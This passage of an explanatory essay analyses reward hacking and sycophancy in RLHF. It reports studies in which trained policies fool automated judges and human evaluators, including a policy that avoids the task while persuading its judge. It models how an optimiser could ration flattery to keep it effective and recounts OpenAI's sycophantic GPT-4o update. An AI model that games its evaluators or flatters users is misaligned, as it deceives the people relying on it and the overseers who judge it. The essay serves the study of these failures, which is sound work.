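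Engineers also have to decide what counts as the same outcome. Sinha and colleagues tested the method on problems such as designing molecules, where it is clear whether two answers match. But two compliments worded differently might count as different outcomes and escape the penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* proposes balancing whole strategies instead, which would avoid this problem if a program could reliably tell which strategy an answer used.

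### Automated judges without memory

Many engineers now use a language model instead of a reward model to judge answers. The judge reads a prompt and an answer, often with a reference solution or a list of written criteria, and returns a verdict. It may reason at length before deciding, but if it sees one answer at a time and keeps no memory of earlier ones, it is as fixed as a reward model.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run that collapsed because the judge, a model with 72 billion parameters, consistently rewarded short phrases of the kind that introduce a solution. The policy stopped solving problems and wrote only those phrases.

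In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence that a trick can become almost universal without losing its reward. They trained smaller judges on the verdicts of a larger "gold-standard" judge, then trained policies against the smaller judges, which gave scores from 0 to 9. They checked the results with the gold-standard judge. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their gold-standard scores eventually fell. Adding a KL penalty did not prevent this.

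Policies trained against reasoning judges scored well with both judges. Liu and colleagues read 100 outputs from one of these policies and found that it consistently used a single strategy, avoiding the task while persuading the judge that the answer was good, yet still scored close to the maximum. They then rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it. Knowing about a tactic and recognising it are separate steps for people too, as the formula in the previous section assumes.

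The same policy also fooled GPT-4.1, a judge it had never trained with, which chose its creative writing over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90 per cent of the time on a public benchmark. When Liu and colleagues instead scored each answer by how often it beat others in its group, training against a non-reasoning judge again led to severe exploitation, and training against a reasoning judge again produced a policy that relied on deceptive outputs.

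In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave the judge a known weakness by adding 0.5 to an answer's score whenever it contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings the policy learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. In five of these six, use of the feature then rose by at least 40 per cent within 100 steps. A model trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 for one trained without it. Because the bonus was constant by design, the experiment shows what a policy does when there is no prevalence cost but doesn't test whether real judges impose one.

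In the other two settings the policy never exploited the bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in the time available. Lyu and colleagues had the same problem with 14 published tricks for fooling judges. Only 19 of 174,760 answers from their original policy matched any of them, so the team added the tricks to its training examples before the main runs. They predicted the first trick to take over would be the one with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge accepts it.

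If a policy writes 256 answers per step, as theirs did, a trick that appears in 4 per cent of them and succeeds 60 per cent of the time earns about six rewards per step, while one that appears in 1.2 per cent and succeeds 90 per cent of the time earns fewer than three. The more common trick should therefore spread first, even though it is less convincing. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, and the trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. Rarity is an advantage for a harmless insect among predators, or for a fraudster whose victims are not expecting fraud, but this result suggests that it is a handicap for a tactic in training. The researchers tested only one small policy on maths problems.

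### What raters already know

A reward model is trained on people's choices, which reflect their outside experience. A rater who has heard years of sales talk may mark down an answer that sounds like it. Training therefore penalizes a tactic for its *past prevalence*, how common it was before the raters gave their judgments, but not for its *current prevalence*, the share of the policy's answers that use it now. In the formula from the previous section, k, the share of receivers who know a tactic, keeps the value it had when engineers collected the choices.

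How common a tactic was in the past can determine which tactic the policy adopts. Suppose the starting model uses each of two tactics in 1 per cent of its answers, and β is again 0.25. If the raters know neither tactic and each adds 2 to the score, both rise to about 49 per cent. If the raters know one of them well enough to halve its bonus, the familiar tactic ends at about 2 per cent and the unfamiliar one at about 95 per cent. The raters' experience protects them against the familiar tactic but does not make the policy much more honest. Jones and Bergen likewise warn that reinforcement learning could find new persuasive shortcuts that exploit weaknesses in people's vigilance.

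Lyu and colleagues ran a similar test. They repeated four training runs with a rule that rejected one known trick from the beginning, as if the judge had already learned to reject it. The policy still exploited the judge in all four. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the trick that had originally taken over first, and a different trick took over only 10 and 20 steps later than the first one had. The researchers had supplied all the available tricks, so the test does not show that a policy would invent a new one.

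Raters may be swayed even by old tactics they know about, just as people who had heard of behavioural economics seemed no better protected in Shaw's charity example. A rater who recognises flattery but enjoys it may still choose the flattering answer, and the reward model will learn that preference.

### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against a stand-in for human judgment also makes a model better at convincing real people. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

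For the questions, Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, they first watched people check code and found that the checkers usually ran a few simple tests. They therefore based the training reward on whether a program passed the two easiest tests in the dataset.

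Thirty-five experienced readers then judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and 10 students of computing or electronics judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They earned more for correct judgments. Approval rose much more than correctness, which barely improved. The false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right, rose sharply:

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | False positives before training | False positives after training |
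|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Reduced effort does not explain why evaluators made more mistakes after training. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and on the programs they spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after it.

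The programs also suggest how training can get around what people have learned from past errors. Evaluators often began by looking for familiar mistakes, such as code that reads past the end of a list. The trained model made fewer of these mistakes, but its programs were harder to read and could still be wrong. One of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27 per cent of the dataset's own tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58 per cent of the dataset's tests, but programs like it usually failed the evaluator's first test.

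Each evaluator saw a question only once, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the trained or the untrained model. This made the comparison fair, but the study measured only how the model exploited evaluators, not how evaluators adapted. To study adaptation, researchers could tell evaluators after each answer whether it had fooled them and see whether they accepted fewer wrong answers after a hundred examples than after ten.

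Later work has cast doubt on how typical these results are. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found that the original code cut the passages so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passages at all, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. In reruns of the original training, the policy chose the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

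When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model, accuracy rose during training from 49 to 72 per cent and the exploitation disappeared. They reran only one of the three settings, the questions with the general reward model, and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. Truncation was milder in the programming task, where about a third of the prompts were cut short, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

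*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from Wen's team. They said that training software commonly truncates long inputs, and that they withheld the passages from the reward model on purpose because people with limited time cannot check long texts either. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

The higher false-positive rates still show that people accepted more wrong answers after this training, but the reruns make the study weak evidence that RLHF usually misleads people. The reruns do not contradict the argument about prevalence. The policy could improve almost nothing but the persuasiveness of its arguments in the original runs. Correct answers earned more reward in the corrected run, and they too could become more common without their reward falling.

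## What changes when the evaluator is updated between rounds

In iterated RLHF, engineers collect new preferences and retrain the reward model after each round, so the assumption of a fixed reward function no longer holds. A tactic that earned extra reward in one round may earn less in the next, depending on why the new preferences differ from the old ones.

Engineers can update an evaluator in three ways. They can *refit* the reward model, which means asking the same raters, whose tastes have not changed, to judge the policy's latest answers. They can hire new raters. Or they can keep raters who have learned from the policy's earlier answers and now judge differently.

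When a tactic works on the raters themselves, only learning by the raters reliably makes it less effective as it becomes more common. Suppose flattery added 2 to an answer's score in the first round, and most answers now open with it. If raters really prefer flattering answers by that much, refitting the evaluator leaves the bonus at 2. New raters may like flattery more or less than the old ones did, but not necessarily because the policy overused it. Raters who have read the same compliment five hundred times may stop caring about it, and then the bonus falls because flattery became common.

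Tactics that fool the reward model but not the raters are an exception. Suppose raters don't care about bullet points, but the reward model has wrongly learned to favour them. Refitting can correct this error, and it works better the more often the policy uses bullet points. If raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers, a tactic used in one answer in a thousand appears about twice in the new data, while a tactic used in half of them appears about a thousand times. Similarly, a spam filter's operators need enough complaints to notice a scam. But refitting can only align the reward model's scores with the raters' preferences, including any weakness for flattery.

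### Refitting to a judge that never changes

Wolf and colleagues credit a team at Anthropic with the first use of iterated RLHF, in 2022. That team's reward model was unreliable for high-scoring answers because it had been trained on too few of them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) write in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* that leading developers now retrain their reward models periodically. But they cite pipelines from 2022 and 2023, and these do not show how often companies do this today.

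Wolf and colleagues studied the process in a simulation. Their policy, a language model with 410 million parameters, answered instructions from AlpacaFarm, a dataset for testing methods that learn from human feedback. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human raters. In each of four rounds, the researchers used this large model to compare answers to 1,000 instructions, trained a much smaller reward model on the comparisons, and trained the policy against the smaller model for 6,000 steps. They then scored the policy's answers with the large model and called the result the gold score.

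They varied three design choices:

- **Preference data.** The small reward model learned from the latest round's comparisons, from a sample of all rounds, or from everything collected so far.
- **Reward models.** The policy trained against the latest reward model or against a combination of all of them.
- **Starting policy.** Each round began from the original model, from the previous round's policy, or from a blend.

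In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy had moved far from the original model. By the fourth round, it stayed positive for every method of combining the data, as long as training restarted from the original model. Using all the data worked best. Most methods improved little after the third round. A small amount of overoptimisation remained after the fourth, so the policy still raised its training score in ways that did not improve the gold score.

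Policies that continued from the previous round performed worst. They did not recover after overoptimising a second time, even though the reward model had improved. Blending the old and new policies helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

The 7-billion-parameter judge was the same in every round. If it had been biased toward flattery, each refit would have made the small reward model reproduce that bias more accurately. The experiment therefore shows a proxy approaching an unchanging judge, and it cannot show whether a judge becomes less responsive to a tactic after repeated exposure.

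The advice to keep all the old data may also depend on that fixed judge, whose first-round choices were still accurate in the fourth round. If real raters had tired of flattery by then, their early choices would have kept the bonus for flattery too high. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) proposes giving older preferences less weight when people's tastes change.

Engineers may not notice a weakness that all their raters share. They often test a reward model on human preferences held out from its training data, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that this test cannot reveal the bias if the held-out preferences come from the same affected group of raters. A reward model that had learned the raters' fondness for flattery would pass. The same problem can arise when language models replace human raters, which the paper predicts will become more common.

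### Whether new raters already know the tactic

Changing the raters can alter the reward even if nobody has learned anything. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent raters from existing preference data. For 18.6 per cent of prompts, this reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. If a company replaced its raters and the extra reward for flattery then fell, it could not conclude that overuse of flattery had caused the fall.

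A tactic that has become common may still work less well on new raters, because they may have used an earlier version of the model at home or at work. If that version flattered everyone, they could recognise flattery on their first day. The loss of effectiveness would then depend on how the released model behaved, perhaps a year earlier, and on how other companies' models had behaved since.

It is unclear how much people learn to recognize AI writing by using language models. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) asked people to judge whether English articles were written by humans or AI. Those who rarely or never used language models did poorly and were overconfident, but five people who often used them for writing did very well. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that frequent users were no better than others at a similar task. *Is Human-Like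 Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) reports that seeing more mixed human and AI writing online does not improve detection and may make AI writing seem more human.

These findings may be compatible, since someone who edits a chatbot's drafts for a living studies its habits closely, while someone who asks it for recipes may not. However, all three concern recognising who wrote a text. A rater might know that a chatbot wrote an answer and still be persuaded by its confident tone.

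Replacing raters can also reduce the share who recognise a tactic, because the old raters take what they learned with them. The formula for advance-fee fraud applies here, with rounds in place of years. Suppose that in each round half of the uninformed raters learn the tactic and the company replaces a tenth of all raters with people who don't know it. Eventually 83 per cent of raters will know the tactic, compared with 50 per cent if the company replaces half of them each round.

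Even raters who stay may learn little. Usually nobody tells them when an answer they chose was wrong, so they have to notice a repeated tactic themselves. A rater who judges twenty answers a week from six different models may never see a pattern.

Raters who notice a pattern may penalize it more than their own reactions warrant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites research in which people who believed their labels would shape a learning system sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it better norms. A rater who still enjoys compliments might choose the plainer answer because she thinks the model flatters too much. The reward for flattery would then fall more than flattery's effect on people who are not trying to teach the model anything.

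### A bonus that shrinks with use

The earlier flattery example shows what could happen when raters learn. The starting model again flatters in 1 per cent of its answers, and β, the strength of the penalty for leaving that model, is 0.25. The bonus, previously fixed at 2, is now 2(1 − p), where p is the share of answers that flattered in the previous round, so raters who saw only flattery in that round give it no bonus.

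Within a round the reward model is fixed, so the formula for the best compromise between reward and penalty still applies. If each round starts from the original model, the new share p′ satisfies

p′/(1 − p′) = (1/99) × exp(2(1 − p)/0.25) = (1/99) × exp(8(1 − p))

| Round | Share in the previous round (p) | Bonus | Share after training (p′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.98 | 96.5% |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.07 | 1.3% |
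| 3 | 1.3% | 1.97 | 96.4% |
| 4 | 96.4% | 0.07 | 1.3% |

Flattery takes over in the first round because raters have hardly seen it. They then stop rewarding it, so it almost disappears in the second round. By the end of that round, raters have forgotten about it and will reward it again, so flattery's share keeps swinging between about 1 and 96 per cent. An inspector who tested the model only after even-numbered rounds would see little flattery and wrongly think the problem was solved.

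The swing occurs only if the reward model measures the new bonus for flattery accurately. When 96.4 per cent of answers flatter, only about 69 of every 1,000 random pairs contain one flattering and one plain answer, and only those pairs show how much raters value flattery. The data therefore contain the least information about the raters' boredom when that boredom is greatest.

The swing also requires each round to restart from the original model. Gauthier and colleagues note that engineers may instead penalise the policy for moving away from the previous round's policy. Each round then multiplies the existing odds of flattery by exp(8(1 − p)), which is never less than 1. The share of flattery rises to 96.5 per cent in the first round, then to 97.3 and 97.8 per cent. Raters have almost stopped rewarding flattery by then, but they don't penalise it, so its share doesn't fall. This may partly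 explain why policies that continued from the previous round did badly in Wolf and colleagues' simulation, although those policies had also lost much of their variety.

Now suppose that raters respond to the average share over many rounds. Once use is steady, the average equals the current share, so p′ and p are the same:

p/(1 − p) = (1/99) × exp(8(1 − p))

At p = 0.45, both sides are about 0.82, so flattery settles near 45 per cent, with a bonus of 1.1. Raters do not need long memories for this to happen. If their impression moves halfway towards the latest share after each round, the shares in the first five rounds are 97, 38, 49, 43 and 46 per cent. Training the reward model on data from every round would also steady the share, because it would average the raters' changing reactions even if the raters reacted only to the latest round.

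At 45 per cent, the policy has adjusted to a reduced bonus but not to the fact that its own flattery reduced it. Training takes the bonus as given, much as a small hotel site takes customers' suspicion as given when it decides whether to post another scarcity message. An optimiser that anticipated the raters' long-run response would behave more like a company that owned every hotel site. It would choose p to maximise

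2p(1 − p) − 0.25 × [p ln(p/0.01) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/0.99)]

The first part is the average reward from flattery, and the second is the penalty. At the maximum, a small increase in p adds as much penalty as reward, which gives

p/(1 − p) = (1/99) × exp(8(1 − 2p))

The solution is about 27 per cent. The 2p replaces p because another flattering answer earns the bonus of 2(1 − p) but also lowers the bonus on all the others, by a total of 2p. At that share, the policy's average gain after the penalty is about 0.23, compared with 0.15 at 45 per cent.

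### Restraint and rationing

The optimiser has learned to cut its use of flattery from 45 to 27 per cent because flattery works better when it is scarce. The bonus rises from 1.10 to 1.45, so a rater would prefer a flattering answer to an equally good plain one 81 per cent of the time, up from 75 per cent. Use of flattery falls by 39 per cent, but the extra choices it wins, beyond the half that two equally good answers should each receive, fall by only about a quarter.

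If compliments were more useful in some conversations than in others, the policy could ration them more selectively. It might keep complimenting people who seek personal advice but answer recipe questions plainly. The total number of compliments would then fall, which would look like an improvement, but the people most likely to be swayed would receive as many as before.

An optimiser can also gain by rationing a tactic over time if raters are forgetful. When they remember only the previous round, alternating between 1 and 96 per cent use earns an average of 0.42 per round after the penalty, compared with 0.23 for steady use at 27 per cent. An optimiser that planned several rounds ahead would therefore hold back the tactic in one round and use it heavily in the next. If raters instead responded to a long-run average, alternating would do worse than steady use at the same average rate, because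 the average reward would be the same and the penalty would be higher.

These figures depend on the assumed bonus. If the bonus fell only to 1 when every answer flattered, flattery would settle at about 67 per cent without any averaging. If raters came to dislike flattery, the bonus would turn negative and training would push the policy to flatter less than the starting model did.

### Stable and optimal points

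The difference between 45 and 27 per cent illustrates a distinction from *performative prediction*, the study of predictions that change what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the data partly reflect its own decisions.

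Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model would do better when each is judged on the data its own use would produce. In the flattery example, the policy corresponds to the bank's model and the raters to the borrowers. The stable point is 45 per cent and the optimal point is 27 per cent.

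Stable points do not always exist. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise. If the model predicts 0, the outcome is 1, so retraining moves the prediction to 1. The outcome then becomes 0, and the predictions alternate forever, as flattery does under forgetful raters. Retraining never reaches the optimal prediction, which is one half. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) studies institutions that choose at random among several models, which can produce a stable mixture even when no single model is stable.

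Retraining reaches a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Perdomo and colleagues use ε for the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the model, γ for how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from its best setting, and β′ for how quickly the slope of the error can change. (They write β′ as β, which already means the penalty here.) Retraining converges if ε is less than γ/β′, and it can fail to converge if ε is larger.

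The flattery example has a similar limit. Near 45 per cent, one extra percentage point of flattery lowers its share in the next round by about two points, so each deviation is about twice as large as the last. Doubling the penalty to β = 0.5 reduces the response to about 0.64 points, and use then settles at about 20 per cent without averaging. A stronger penalty can therefore stop the policy from overreacting to raters, even though it does not improve their judgment.

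Wolf and colleagues apply the theory with the roles reversed, so that the reward model makes the predictions and the policy responds to them. They conclude that iterated RLHF is not guaranteed to converge quickly, because a small change in the reward model can greatly change the optimal policy.

Even when retraining converges, the result may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which a stable model can be arbitrarily worse than the optimal one. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that earlier methods for reinforcement learning with a policy-dependent reward all aimed for a stable policy, and seeks a method that can find the optimal one.

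Perdomo and colleagues also assume that deploying the same model always produces the same data. This assumption fails when raters have memories, because a flattering policy gets higher ratings from people who have not encountered it before. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes an extension in which people respond gradually and the designer optimises for their eventual response, as in the 27 per cent calculation.

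### An optimiser that looks ahead

Gauthier and colleagues tried to build this kind of foresight into RLHF. In their analysis, an answer's full value to the policy is its current score plus a term for how training on that answer will change the reward model's later scores. If the reward model overrates an answer, the next refit will probably lower its score, so a policy that looks ahead discounts it. Standard training ignores this second term. They argue that it can therefore enter a cycle in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforce those errors. They call this cycle *alignment collapse*.

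This seems to conflict with Wolf and colleagues' finding that retraining reduced overoptimisation, but differences in the reward models may explain why. In Gauthier and colleagues' small simulations, collapse was especially likely when the reward model was too simple to represent people's true preferences. In their language-model experiment, they retrained only the reward model's final layer. Wolf and colleagues retrained the whole reward model from the same starting point each round, and their larger reward models did better.

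Gauthier and colleagues tested two corrections on a policy with about a billion parameters. One used the simulated rater's true preferences to measure how far the reward model overrated an answer. On 817 questions designed to test truthfulness, another language model rated the corrected policy's answer higher 440 times and the standard policy's 256 times. The other correction estimated the error from recent changes in the reward model, which is more practical because real raters' preferences are unknown. The policy with this correction won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374.

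The simulated rater was also frozen in these tests. The corrected policy accounted for refitting removing errors, whereas the optimiser in the flattery example accounted for people tiring of a trick. The same formula can also have the opposite effect, raising an answer's value if training on it would push the reward model towards overrating it. If real raters could come to like flattery, an optimiser that looked ahead would have a reason to encourage this.

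### Training the policy and the judge together

Some researchers update the judge continually during training. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), each step first improves the policy and then retrains the judge, a reward model, on one right and one wrong answer to the same maths problem. A program picks the right answer by comparing the policy's own attempts with a reference solution. A second language model then creates the wrong answer by rewriting the right one to end in an incorrect result.

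A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 54.9 per cent on five sets of maths problems before it was trained against a reward model. Training it against a fixed reward model lowered its score to 38.9 per cent, while training both models together raised it to 58.0 per cent. With the fixed reward model, the reward rose almost to its maximum as accuracy fell, but with the updated one it stayed at around half the maximum.

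Much of the result is due to the program that checked answers, since using it alone as the reward gave 57.5 per cent, half a point less than joint training. The wrong answers used to retrain the reward model were also artificial rather than tricks the policy had discovered. The experiment therefore shows that updating a judge against verified answers can prevent exploitation, but not that a judge learns to recognise a tactic through repeated exposure.

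*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) reports a similar result in robotics. On two tasks with a real robot arm, refitting the reward model to the robot's own attempts between rounds gave success rates 8 to 12 percentage points higher than leaving it fixed. Whether an attempt succeeded was a physical fact, so the standard behind the reward did not change.

*J-Zero* (2026) trains three models together, one to write tasks, one to solve them and one to judge the solutions. Over successive rounds, the judge's accuracy in a separate test rose from 85.1 to 89.8 per cent on difficult comparisons and fell from 97.4 to 96.7 per cent on easy ones. This looks more like discernment than wariness, as defined earlier, because the judge became better at choosing between close alternatives. But the test did not measure whether the judge resisted the tactics the solver used most.

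*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to penalizing a tactic because the policy uses it. One model, the Hacker, looks for ways to exploit the reward, and another, the Auditor, learns to detect them. After a warm-up period, the Auditor learns only while the Hacker is evading it. If the Auditor learned too fast, the Hacker would get no useful signal, and if it learned too slowly, it would miss new exploits. The Auditor also keeps a store of old exploits that it still fails to detect, so that its training concentrates on the hardest cases. The Hacker trains against a target that changes slowly. According to the paper, this prevents oscillation by keeping the Hacker from overfitting to the Auditor's current state, much as longer memories reduce the swings in flattery.

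Other methods rewrite the *rubric*, the list of criteria that a judge applies. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) does so when rewards stay saturated, meaning the scores no longer separate better answers from worse ones. This could happen because a trick has spread to every answer or because the policy has mastered the task. *HarnessRL* (2026) distinguishes these cases by first checking whether meeting a criterion reflects real quality. If it does not, the system proposes a new rubric and regrades the recorded answers. It accepts the new rubric only if their average score falls, so a trick loses value because the system has detected the policy using it.

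Joint training can also go wrong if the policy and the judge come to share a mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that mutual adaptation can make such errors stable, and recommends tying the judge to outside preferences or giving it a rigorous adversary. A program can check a maths answer against a reference solution, or whether a robot arm completed its task, but it can't check whether a compliment was deserved. For tactics such as flattery, the outside evidence has to come from people, either raters or those who use the model after its release.

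## How people respond once a system is used by millions

Raters see only a small sample of a model's answers, but after release the same model may answer hundreds of millions of people. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in the spring of 2025. If a model with that many users began to open most answers with a compliment, compliments would become far more common in chatbot conversations within days, even if no other company changed its models.

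### Who bears the cost at each step

Suppose a newly released model praises people's business plans whether or not they are good. This first harms the users who believe the praise. One of them may leave her job for a plan that a frank friend would have criticised, and she may not learn of the mistake for a year. Meanwhile, the developer may gain because pleased users come back. The model will usually keep praising bad plans until the company updates or replaces it.

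Some users then notice the pattern. They might see the model praise a weak plan as warmly as a strong one, or compare its answers with a colleague's. After that, they learn less from its praise even when they deserve it, and have to check their plans another way.

When millions of people use a system, someone is likely to notice its habits early. Suppose one user in a million recognises a habit in a given week and posts about it. With 500 million users, that would mean 500 posts, while a trial with 50,000 people would probably produce none. A habit can become public knowledge within days, even though most people have encountered it only a few times.

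Once the pattern has a name, people who had not noticed it can look for it. The developer loses some trust, and its rivals may too, because users may start to discount praise from any chatbot. If the developer acts on complaints or new preference data, it also pays for the repair. Overuse of the tactic affects the policy only at this stage, when the company retrains it, changes its instructions or withdraws it, none of which compensates the woman who left her job.

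### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI went through this sequence in less than a week. It began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version was noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

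By Sunday, the company had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The first correction came about three days after the release began, and the full reversal about five days after.

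The tests before release had mostly looked good. OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of prompts and gave it to a small number of users in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups of people at the same time. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that these users liked the new version.

Some expert testers felt GPT-4o's behaviour was slightly off, but did not specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, yet no release test measured it. The company trusted the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

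The update also added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that this reward and several other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

Feedback from real users probably increased the reward for compliments here, whereas in the earlier flattery example, feedback from people who had tired of compliments reduced it.

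OpenAI's two accounts give few details of what users reported. The first describes the model as "overly flattering or agreeable" and acknowledges that such conversations can be unsettling and cause distress. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the episode, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The commentator does not know how often this happens but argues that the update made an existing problem much worse.

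### Whether the flattery wore out

The episode shows that many people can notice a tactic quickly, but not that the tactic became less effective with repetition. To show that, OpenAI would need evidence that the same users responded less well to flattering answers after receiving them for several days. Neither account includes such figures.

The favourable test and the later complaints could both have been accurate. Suppose 55 per cent of users prefer the new version, 40 per cent do not care and 5 per cent strongly dislike it. A trial with 10,000 people would show a clear majority in favour. Among 500 million users, the same version would annoy 25 million people, some of whom have large audiences. The company might withdraw it even though the average user liked it as much as in the trial.

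The update may have made the flattery cruder as well as more frequent. Someone who receives absurd praise for an ordinary question can recognise it as flattery the first time.

One of OpenAI's remarks hints that flattery may become less effective with repetition. In its first account, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That would matter if users tire of compliments. For illustration, suppose they approve of 60 per cent of flattering answers in their first week and 45 per cent in their eighth, compared with 50 per cent of plain answers throughout. A test in the first week would favour flattery, even though users would prefer plain answers by the eighth.

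But OpenAI was describing something it had failed to consider, not a decline it had measured. Its remark would also fit users who come to depend on flattery, and the company mentioned concerns about emotional over-reliance. The speed of the reversal also suggests that users noticed the flattery, rather than that it gradually lost its effect. LinkedIn members were still adjusting to a different number of ads after three months. However, a heavy ChatGPT user could have received a hundred flattering answers by the Sunday, which may have been enough for the effect to weaken.

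A staggered release could distinguish between the two explanations. If a company gave an update to randomly chosen groups a week apart, it could compare ratings from people who had used it for three weeks with ratings from people who received it that morning. Both groups would have heard the same news about the model, so any difference would have to come from their own experience of it.

After the episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and would block a launch over it even if A/B tests looked good. Because it has learned to check for flattery, the company could then block a later model that flatters users, even if most users still like it.

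### Who can recognise AI writing

Complaints depend on somebody recognising a pattern. Studies of a related skill, telling AI writing from human writing, seem to conflict. Much of the difference probably comes from the readers' experience, whether they received feedback and what kind of text they read.

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, by Jenna Russell and her colleagues, five frequent users judged whether 300 non-fiction articles were written by AI, as half of them were. Their majority vote was wrong about only one article, although nobody told them which of their answers were correct. On the first 60 articles, they identified 93 per cent of the AI-written ones on average and mistook about 3 per cent of the human ones for AI. Four people without this experience identified 57 per cent of the AI-written articles but also mistook about 52 per cent of the human ones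 for AI, so they were almost guessing.

The inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the experienced readers knew which words the models overused and that people make more grammatical mistakes than models do.

A majority vote makes a single reader look more accurate than they are. If five people are each right 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, their majority is right 99 per cent of the time. Two of the five readers had partly learned the patterns of particular models. One caught only 59 per cent of the AI articles overall. This reader did well until the articles came from o1-Pro, a newer OpenAI model, then caught 17 per cent of those, and none when the researchers had o1-Pro disguise its style. The other relied heavily on words ChatGPT often uses and made more mistakes on articles by Claude, a model from Anthropic.

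Using a chatbot may help people learn to recognize AI writing because they know that an AI wrote every draft, whereas people reading the news usually don't know which articles are AI-written.

The experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* tested whether feedback helps people tell AI writing from human writing. Each of 254 Czech speakers saw 17 pairs of short passages, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and tried to pick the human one. A randomly chosen group learned after each pair whether they had been right. This group picked correctly 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for the rest. Their odds of picking correctly rose by about 5 per cent with each pair, while the others did not improve.

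Every pair contained one passage of each kind, so nobody could do better by suspecting everything. The feedback therefore improved people's ability to tell the passages apart rather than making them warier. Without feedback, people were least accurate when they felt most certain. They seem to have assumed that the more readable passage was the human one, and they had no way to discover that this was often wrong.

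Some kinds of text also give readers fewer clues. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?*, 19 people who studied or worked with language models distinguished human from machine text correctly 87.6 per cent of the time on average, across 16 sets of texts in nine languages. Accuracy was 80 per cent for Vietnamese news, but close to chance for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles (51 per cent) and for tweets in Arabic dialects. Tweets are short, and models train on a great deal of Wikipedia, which probably makes its style easy for them to reproduce. The Czech passages were only about 100 words long, which may partly explain why even people with feedback did much worse than Russell's experienced readers.

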